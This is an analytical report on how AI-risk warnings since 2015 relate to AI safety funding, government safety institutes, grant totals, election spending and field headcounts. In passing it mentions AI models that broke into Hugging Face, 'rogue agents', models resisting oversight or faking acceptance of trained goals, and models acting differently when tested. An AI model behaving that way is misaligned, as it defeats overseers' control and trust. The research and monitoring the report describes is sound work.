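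The sample is small, and the two students acknowledged its bias. People who fully believed in a pause may have been less willing to explain themselves, or more. The interviews also took place after publication, mostly in April and May, when it was clear that no lab was about to stop, so some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they had expected a pause. Still, if the respondents are at all typical, the policies of the following months are a fairer test of the letter than the training runs that continued. The letter did somewhat better by that test because governments started to pay attention, although British officials never credited it.

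### Who had paid for the warning

The extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had funded the center in April 2023, the month before the statement, according to its record of a later grant. In a 2024 review, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, counted the statement among the successes of 2023. He called the center "one of our AI grantees" and cited the statement's worldwide headlines as evidence that Open Philanthropy's early commitment to AI safety had raised awareness of the risks.

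Safety money therefore came both before and after the warning, and the earlier donors deserve part of the credit for whatever governments then did. The same is true of the pause letter, since donors also paid for FLI's work. A funder reviewing its own year has reason to claim credit for a famous success, and Berger acknowledged that its role in such events was sometimes modest. A grant to an organization also doesn't show that the funder asked for a particular statement or even knew about it. But without such grants, there might have been no professional staff to collect hundreds of signatures from eminent people.

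Berger also wrote that other grantees had contributed to the UK summit and the US executive order. If so, organizations with the same funder were working on the public warning and on the policies that followed it. Those advising governments could have influenced policy without any public warning. An outsider who saw only the warning and then the summit would credit the warning with their work.

Open Philanthropy chose to stop funding the center, which was behind the most quoted warning of 2023. Its later grant to the center, of $1,866,559, was an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations.

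### The institutes three years on

Britain's institute counts as durable capacity, though it has some weak points. It has lasted three years under three prime ministers from two parties. The government has given it a budget to 2030, and its work no longer depends on the attention AI received in 2023. The American institute has also survived, but on a much smaller scale.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) allots the institute £240 million over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. That is about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget for the period. In May 2026 The New York Times put the institute's total government backing at £360 million, about $480 million. This total probably includes the four-year allotment and earlier money, so adding the two figures would double-count some of the funding.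 The American body will receive about $10 million this year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual average.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Officials cited cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and the need to keep up with what new systems can do. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Neither account mentions "Pacing the Frontier" or Jacob Coxon's resignation, though both came in the previous three months. The same package included £165 million for defenses against biological threats, much of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. That money hardly counts as AI safety research, though ministers announced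 it under the heading of AI security.

Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, up from the "over 30" it reported in an early description. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, and its free testing software, Inspect, is used well beyond Britain. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published findings within six days.

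Some of this talent would otherwise have gone to industry. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, took the job after Harvard instead of one at a San Francisco technology company. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, joined and then sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth a small fraction of its present value at the time. The institute also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute. That is about five times what FLI promised its 37 teams in 2015, although some of the money comes from outside the government.

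Keeping people is harder than attracting them. Below the most senior posts, pay stops at £145,000 a year, and many of the staff gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty," which suggests they expect to leave. Berger said in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that government institutes in Britain, America and elsewhere have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff." He offered no figures, and he was arguing that philanthropists should fund similar work outside government. But the British institute had only an interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

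The UK AI Safety Institute's remit has also changed. Sunak wanted it to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; he did not list bias. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the change as a turn toward defense and national security, and pointed to a new partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory.

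The change affected safety research on keeping AI under control less than the new name suggests. The institute still studies whether models recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, and the Alignment Project began after the renaming. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a minister listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects.

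A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers give the institute early access because they respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Asked about giving the institute binding powers, the same minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. The institute therefore still relies on companies to give it access, and they don't tell it how they train their models. A company could end that access if it stopped respecting the institute or came under pressure from Washington to keep foreigners out, and a large budget would be little help.

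In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer in the House of Lords, that such a reorganization takes 12 months, which is "an eternity in AI." The extra £120 million came about three months later, so the institute kept its political support despite the upheaval.

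The American institute has fared worse. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. Its budget is about $10 million, while Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, received $36 million in a single philanthropic grant in November 2025. By May 2026, however, the administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting AI models.

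## Grant totals from 2015 to 2026

Private donors were funding AI safety work before the first warnings, so their grants provide a longer record than government budgets do. Yearly totals grew from a few million dollars in 2015 to a projected $1 billion or more in 2026, but the increases didn't consistently follow the warnings. Totals stayed small for two years after the 2015 letter, and the biggest donor's technical grants seem to have fallen after 2022, despite the attention the warnings drew in 2023. That donor's giving rose sharply in 2025, starting months before the third wave of warnings.

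No one has tracked the whole period with one definition of AI safety funding, so a yearly series has to combine several sources. For the early years, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up what organizations spent on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, collects later estimates and totals the grants in funders' databases. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's public grants by research topic. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reports its own totals in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

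| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending across the field, including company researchers | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Same | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, as forecast that February | AI Impacts |
| 2018 | No comparable total | | |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruist donors | 80,000 Hours, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
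| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk | Toby Ord, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2021 | No comparable total | | |
| 2022 | $62.1 million | Open Philanthropy's public technical grants, without evaluations | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | Same | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
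| 2024 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants | Coefficient Giving |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | Grants from all major sources, some of them public or corporate | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy's commitments for technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | Coefficient Giving |
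| 2025 | $351 million | Its commitments for technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Same, projected in September | Coefficient Giving |

The 2015 figure is money that organizations had spent on a narrow set of projects, while the 2026 figure is money promised for a much broader set, so the 300-fold difference between them greatly overstates growth. Only rows with the same definition are comparable. On that basis, Coefficient Giving's technical grants grew 3.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, and its wider portfolio slightly more than doubled.

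### Why the totals disagree

The same grant can be counted in different years, depending on whether it is dated by when the money was promised, when it was paid or when the work was done. FLI paid out about $2.6 million of its first grants in 2015, but AI Impacts counted none of it that year. Because universities take months to process new money, AI Impacts assigned 37 percent of the grants to 2016, 31 percent to 2017 and the rest to later years.

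Grant databases usually count a multi-year grant in the year it was promised, which overstates the money available in that year. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million for five years. The center could spend about $2.2 million a year, but a chart of annual grants shows all $11 million in 2021.

The totals depend even more on which grants count as AI safety. Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024 include $28 million, $46 million, $63.6 million and $168 million.

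The $168 million covers technical safety, security (including protecting AI models from theft) and field-building (including courses and mentoring for people entering the field). The $46 million, which Open Philanthropy had earlier rounded to $50 million, covers only technical safety. If the $168 million includes all of that $46 million, the other $122 million went to security and field-building. Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy, which isn't in the description of the $168 million, so its total AI giving may have been higher.

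A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* got the $63.6 million figure by going through the 2024 grant data. The figure probably includes some policy grants but leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy hadn't published.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found the lowest figure, $28 million, in the public database by October. At that pace, the year's total would have been about $34 million, so the missing months explain only about a third of the gap between $28 million and $46 million. The database is also incomplete, which probably explains much of the rest. Open Philanthropy generally leaves out money that it directs for donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors accounted for about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed across all causes in 2024.

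Open Philanthropy also publishes some grants late and doesn't publish others at all. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a compilation of grants by effective altruist funders, thought the database might lack as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The compiler then added unpublished grants to the figures for 2024 and 2025, and warned that this made them "really not comparable with earlier years." A chart combining the two kinds of data would show a jump in giving even if donors had given the same amount every year.

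Grant labels can also distort the totals. In 2022 a reader of *Historical EA funding data*, the earlier version of that compilation, looked for Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year and found only one, worth $1.8 million. The compiler replied that the downloadable file keeps a single label for each grant. One grant of more than $13 million had both an AI label and a broader "Longtermism" label, but the file kept only "Longtermism", so anyone who filtered for AI would have missed it.

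### Small sums, then large grants

The AI safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI, according to AI Impacts. Spending nearly doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and researchers at AI companies started working on safety. The totals don't show why MIRI's donors gave, though they may have been responding to Bostrom's book or to Musk. The effect of FLI's grants showed in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs.

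Some of this growth came from higher pay. The AI Impacts tally valued each company researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in those years. Such a move could raise a researcher's measured cost about tenfold, even if they did the same amount of safety research.

Open Philanthropy had given only about $7.5 million to AI safety by October 2016, mostly to Russell's Berkeley center, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2017 it promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, nearly three times what AI Impacts expected the entire field to spend that year. People who had grown rich from the 2017 surge in cryptocurrency prices also gave to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.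 By 2019, effective altruist donors were spending about $40 million a year on AI safety.

This growth came between the first two waves of warnings. The 2015 letter may have helped start it by making the subject respectable, but no new public warning on the same scale preceded the larger grants.

The next large increase also came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665 million, far more than any other gift to the field. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Buterin. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the Future Fund. By August the fund had promised about $32 million to AI safety projects, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit research lab building an AI research assistant, and $50,000 for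 one person to do six months of research.

FTX went bankrupt that November, and the Future Fund closed. Many recipients had to return donations made after August 11. The $32 million figure excludes those donations but may still be too high, because the fund may not have paid all the grants it had promised. A donor about half as large as Open Philanthropy's technical program had entered the field and left it within a year. Its entry and exit were unrelated to the warnings of 2015 and 2023, but they affect any comparison of giving before and after the pause letter.

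### The fall after 2022

According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Open Philanthropy's technical grants also peaked in 2022. Excluding evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave), its public grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83 percent below the peak. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out in the middle of this decline.

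Leaving out evaluations makes the fall look much steeper. Evaluations were one of Open Philanthropy's main interests at the time, and in 2024 it spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, out of a technical total that it estimated at $50 million. The remaining $25 million or so is more than twice the projection but still well below the 2022 figure.

The analysis has other weaknesses. Its author spent a few hours on it, classified most grants by their names alone, and counted field-building as technical work. Open Philanthropy's own total seems not to count field-building, so part of the apparent fall could come from the difference in definitions. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged in early 2025 that its technical spending in 2024 had been "too slow." At least, the 2023 warnings didn't quickly increase technical grants from the donor best placed to make them.

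Other funding did appear after those warnings. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million safety fund. OpenAI announced its own $10 million in research grants that December. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Together with Britain's £100 million, these sums suggest that governments and AI companies increased their funding more readily in 2023 than the field's main philanthropist did.

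### The rise of 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and planned to give at least $40 million over the following months. By the end of the year, it had given $157 million across more than 200 technical grants. The increase began well before FLI published its call to prohibit superintelligence that October.

In March 2026, Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. By September, the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

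The August total came soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier." Of all the jumps in giving, this one best matches the timing of a wave of public warnings. But the staff had spent the spring, before either event, finding ways to approve grants faster. A single month is also a poor guide to the yearly rate because it can include several large multi-year grants.

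The $1 billion projected for AI may not all be paid in 2026. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving would give away about $2 billion this year across all its causes. Roughly half was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would leave about $1 billion for everything else, including AI, but Coefficient Giving had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity and was expanding its work on farm animals. The AI and overall figures are consistent only if they are loosely rounded or count different things. The AI figure may include grants promised for payment after 2026.

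### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving has made most of its largest grants very recently. More than half of all its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, date from 2026. Several of the biggest AI grants went to these recipients:

- Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research. It is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs.
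- Redwood Research received $36,566,000 in November 2025 to study how to control AI systems that might resist oversight, and how models can pretend to accept the goals they are trained on. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for it over the next two years.
- Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, had its funding renewed with $68 million over three years.
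- Kairos, which runs programs for people entering the field, received $50 million for two years.

The Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman received a first grant of $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

These grants are much larger than those of a year earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its public list of AI grants, lists $4,132,488 for Epoch AI in early 2025, along with $615,000 for the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and $441,613 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Epoch's new grant averages nearly $23 million a year. Until the end of 2024, half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were below about $257,000.

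Larger budgets don't buy proportionally more research. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries so they can compete with AI companies for staff. Both may be good uses of the money, since some experiments need a lot of computing and some researchers won't join for lower pay. But if an organization doubles everyone's pay, its budget grows much faster than its research output.

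### How much depends on one donor

Open Philanthropy provided 57 percent of the $111.2 million in the 2024 table posted under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was second with $13.2 million, most of it from Jaan Tallinn. The National Science Foundation was third with $10 million, just ahead of OpenAI's research grants.

Open Philanthropy's true share was probably higher. The table used the $63.6 million estimate for it, far below the $168 million it later reported for its broader work. Some of the other funders also relied on its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, got about 40 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

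Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away across all causes. Other donors are becoming more important. They provided over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of that year's total, but they can direct their money to particular causes, so it isn't clear how much went to AI.

This concentration makes it harder to infer the warnings' effect from yearly totals. If thousands of people had each doubled their donations after a famous letter, the letter would be a plausible cause. When one organization provides most of the money, a jump may reflect a new head of grantmaking or a faster approval process. Internal problems may also reduce the totals. When they fell after 2022, Open Philanthropy blamed its slow spending partly on difficulty hiring senior staff.

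Concentrated funding also leaves recipients vulnerable to losing their main funder. Resolution has no other funders yet, though it hopes to find some once it has results. Even a well-known organization can lose its main supporter, as the Center for AI Safety did when Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding it.

Tallinn's fund has been the most consistent alternative. It had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, including about $30 million in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave an estimated $46 million. In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations, 86 percent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The AI share, about $29 million, was roughly the same as in 2023, while Coefficient Giving's portfolio had grown to $351 million. Tallinn was already funding the field before 2014,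 so his giving can't be attributed to the public warnings.

Buterin's gift was larger than everything Tallinn's fund has given, but FLI has spent it slowly. One reader of the *Overview* guessed that FLI would give out much less than $30 million in 2024, and the 2024 table lists an estimated $5 million in FLI grants. Newer donors include Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, which was starting to make larger grants when *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* surveyed the field.

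### Money from AI companies' shares

The next large donors may be shareholders in AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have been planning to go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, belonging to Anthropic's founders and employees and to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give about $37 billion, which Berger rounded to $40 billion when he spoke to Smith.

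Most of that would go to other causes, because $40 billion a year is several times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. But AI safety funding is low enough that even a small share would greatly increase it. One percent of $37 billion is $370 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation already plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to TNW. Only part of that will go to AI safety, because Berger listed "AI resilience" among its main areas with others such as curing diseases.

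OpenAI has also promised $7.5 million to Britain's Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Such grants can pay for useful research, but they also make some researchers dependent on a company whose products they may need to criticize.

TNW pointed out that relying on these fortunes would also make safety budgets rise and fall with the value of the companies that grantees examine. Ransohoff's estimate could approach $100 billion a year if the companies doubled in value and owners gave more generously. It could also collapse if AI shares did, even if the systems already in use were just as dangerous. Grantees already lost funding when FTX collapsed and wiped out a donor's fortune.

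Safety funding has grown, but it is still small next to spending on AI development. Anthropic, one of several leading developers, raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. That is about 30 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety this year.

### Election spending

Some of the money now goes to politics. AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates of both parties in the 2026 US election cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), published three weeks before the vote. That is slightly more than Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2024. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

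Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

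Safety donors therefore seem to have outspent the best-known group on the other side, although the two figures come from different counts. Adding up groups' spending can also count the same money twice when one group gives to another. For example, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a separate super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety.

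Adding election spending to the grant totals would overstate the field's research budget, because election spending is advocacy. It also responds to different events. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing how much money Leading the Future was raising, and he mentioned no public warning about AI.

### The critics' larger tallies

Critics of the field cite much larger sums than the yearly totals. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher, who estimated that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants came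 to $157 million in 2025.

Much of the difference arises because Weiss-Blatt was adding up many years of giving. Most of the rest comes from FLI's $665 million, which two earlier tallies of $500 million and $883 million had left out, according to a post of hers saved in *Test Information Space*, an online bookmark collection. Adding it brought the tallies to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The lower of the two original tallies is close to the total in funders' records. The figures in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* add up to about $430 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund, the Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The main dispute is over when to count the $665 million gift to FLI. Weiss-Blatt counted all of it when FLI received it, while people who track grants count the money as FLI hands it out. Either method is reasonable, but using both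 would count the same dollars twice. FLI also works on other dangers, so not all of the gift is for AI.

The field's own supporters have since published a higher total. *Announcing Trace* describes a database that records $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders. Manifund, the funding platform that runs it, makes best guesses for funders that don't report their grants and mostly uses AI to label each grant's cause. The total is therefore rough, but it makes Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion look credible.

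The grant totals don't support Sacks's conclusion that donors manufactured public distrust. Much of the money funded research and training, and some is still in FLI's endowment. To show this, he would need evidence of how much donors spent on persuasion and whether it changed anyone's mind.

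## New organizations, headcounts and hiring

Counts of organizations and staff are a more direct measure of whether talent moved than grant totals are. About 30 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2017. By 2025 there were about 600, with roughly 500 more in governance and advocacy. But technical groups were forming just as quickly in the two years before the 2023 warnings as in the years after. The formation of new governance groups matches the timing of the warnings more closely.

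### Counting the staff

The most complete public count of AI safety staff dates from September 2025. Its compiler used Google Search and an AI research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on AI safety. The technical list has 70 entries and about 620 active FTEs. The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has 45 entries and 489 FTEs. In 2022 the compiler had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, so the estimated total nearly tripled in three years.

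Technical staff grew by 21 percent a year, according to a curve the compiler fitted to the figures, doubling about every three and a half years. The number of technical organizations grew slightly faster, at 24 percent a year. Growth was slow from 2010 to 2020 and fast afterwards.

The curve can't show whether people joined after a particular warning. The list gives only each organization's recent size, so earlier figures depend on founding dates and assumptions. In the 2022 version, the compiler assumed that every group had grown in a straight line from zero. Suppose a group started in 2015, had five staff until 2022, hired 15 more in 2023 and stayed at 20 until 2025. The straight-line method would show it adding two people every year, with no surge in 2023.

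Rough estimates made at the time avoid this problem. They put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. If the 2017 figure is even nearly right, the 2015 letter and the $7 million of grants that followed had not produced a large workforce by then. Estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 300, and one of the higher ones had an uncertainty range of 100 to 1,500. Some of the apparent surge after 2020 therefore comes from counting more kinds of work.

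The growth in non-technical staff is harder to trust. Organizations that already existed by 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the 2025 count, yet the compiler's total for all non-technical work in 2022 was only about 100. One reader thought even that was too high and suggested 55. The older organizations probably did hire more people, but the compiler probably also included more of these organizations in the later count.

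### What the founding dates suggest

Founding dates are easier to check than old staff numbers. Sorted by date, the two lists look like this:

| Founded | Technical entries | Non-technical entries |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 4 | 3 |
| 2014–2017 | 7 | 7 |
| 2018–2020 | 5 | 9 |
| 2021–2022 | 24 | 6 |
| 2023 to September 2025 | 30 | 20 |

Only seven technical groups appeared after the first wave of warnings, fewer than two a year. Five of them date from 2016, the year after the open letter, about when one would expect a response. The seven include OpenAI and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and their founders had their own reasons for starting them.

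The 24 technical entries from 2021 and 2022 can't be a response to the 2023 letters. Apart Research appears twice among them, which leaves 23, or between 11 and 12 a year. The 30 entries from 2023 onward cover two years and eight months, or about 11 a year. If the smaller Apart entry is the duplicate, the groups from 2021–2022 have about 240 FTEs in total, as do the groups from 2023–2025.

The founding dates show no sign of a surge in technical organizations after the pause letter. The warnings could still have helped keep the pace steady. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy's technical grants seem to have fallen in 2023, so fewer people might have started groups without the warnings.

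The non-technical list does grow faster from around 2023. Fifteen of its organizations started in the five years from 2018 to 2022, or three a year, and then 20 started in less than three years, or more than seven a year. The new ones include the advocacy group Pause AI, whose name echoes the March letter's demand. They also include three government bodies (Britain's institute, its American counterpart and the European Union's AI Office), which together have 85 of the newer organizations' 195 FTEs. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have prompted many of the same people to act, so the timing alone doesn't separate the letters' effect from that of the products.

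The count ends in September 2025, a month before the third wave began. Growth of 21 percent a year would bring the 620 technical FTEs to about 750 by September 2026, but that estimate is extrapolated from a growth curve.

### Errors in the dates

Several dates in the list are wrong or misleading. It has Open Philanthropy starting in 2017, although Open Philanthropy paid for part of FLI's grants program in 2015. It describes MIRI as a new advocacy organization founded in 2024, but MIRI had existed since 2000 and had changed its work. It dates METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, to 2023 and gives it 31 full-time equivalent staff. But METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, so the team existed before it took that name. Correcting METR's date would shift some of the growth to before the 2023 warnings.

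Missing groups probably distort the picture more. The two lists contain 115 entries and record only three closures, all in 2024. New organizations fail more often than that in most fields, so the compiler probably missed some that had already closed. Ought, a research lab that FTX's Future Fund promised $5 million, is on neither list. The omissions make it look as if fewer groups started around 2015 than really did, because those groups have had ten years to close, and this makes recent years look better by comparison.

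A researcher at CHAI objected that the compiler had counted only people at AI safety organizations, which left out many academics who spend most of their time on AI safety without using the label or belonging to a listed group. He thought some staff at listed organizations did other work, but expected the undercount to be larger than this overcount. He also noted that the list omitted many Chinese groups and gave 10 technical FTEs for CHAI, which had about 18.

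The compiler accepted the main point, agreed that the total was only a proxy for the field's size, and considered adding a category for unlisted researchers. When asked whether the AI tool had supplied the staff numbers, the compiler said the tool had only found organizations and the estimates came from those organizations' websites.

A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said, by contrast, that the list overcounted the center. It gave the center 25 FTEs, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The compiler conceded that 25 might be too high. Because one entry was too low by nearly half and another may have been up to four times the correct number, the totals are better evidence of the field's rough size than of its growth in any one year.

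Organizations' headcounts would miss a professor who switched to safety research after reading the pause letter but stayed in the same department. The number of Google Scholar profiles that list AI governance as an interest rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but some of those people may only have relabeled their existing work.

### Who is left from the first wave

All seven technical groups from 2014–2017 were still active in 2025. This result was almost guaranteed because whoever compiled the list mainly looked for existing groups, so it isn't a survival rate. What happened to the people and groups that were visible in 2014 and 2015 is better evidence of survival.

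Of the four non-profits that Hawking and his co-authors named in 2014, only CSER is still counted as a research organization, with about three FTEs. FHI closed in 2024. MIRI stopped doing technical research that year and turned to advocacy. It is listed with 10 research FTEs before the change and 5 advocacy FTEs afterwards. FLI is also listed as an advocacy group.

A year after the 2023 warnings, FHI closed and MIRI moved people out of research and into warning the public. The danger of AI was far better known by then than in 2014, but public attention did not keep either research program going. MIRI's shift was also the opposite of what the 2015 signatories had asked for.

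Some of the people FLI's grants supported have lasted better than the institutions. Steinhardt, who ran a workshop with the program's support in 2016, now has a research group of about nine FTEs. Russell's center has 10 or 18, depending on the source, and Evans's organization, Truthful AI, has three. AI Impacts, which could afford one part-time researcher in 2015, now has about three. Together, these groups have roughly 25 to 33 FTEs ten years later. The researchers might have built them without FLI's money, but the groups provide lasting capacity in a field that had about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017.

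### MATS, from five fellows to 120

The best-documented route into AI safety work is MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer course to prepare software engineers for safety careers. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, according to Coefficient Giving. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and employs a few dozen people. Berger, who told this story as an example of a successful early bet, disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

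The first grant came in 2019, midway between the 2015 letter and the 2023 pause letter. A funder already committed to the field took a risk by funding some students, and no prominent warning was involved.

Applications are a better measure of public interest, because anyone can apply. Longterm Wiki reports 461 applicants to MATS for summer 2023. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of the program's records, covers later cohorts.

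| Cohort | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Winter cohorts attract fewer people, so the summers are the fairest comparison. Applications grew about 2.6 times between the summers of 2023 and 2024, then by 23 percent the next year and 52 percent the year after. MATS's *Summer 2026* notes that applications usually open several months before a program begins. Most people in the 2023 pool therefore probably applied before the extinction statement of May 30, and those in the 2024 pool applied after it. Of all the figures on people, the jump from 2023 to 2024 fits the second wave best. However, it also fits the spread of ChatGPT, and the 2023 count comes from a less reliable source than the later ones.

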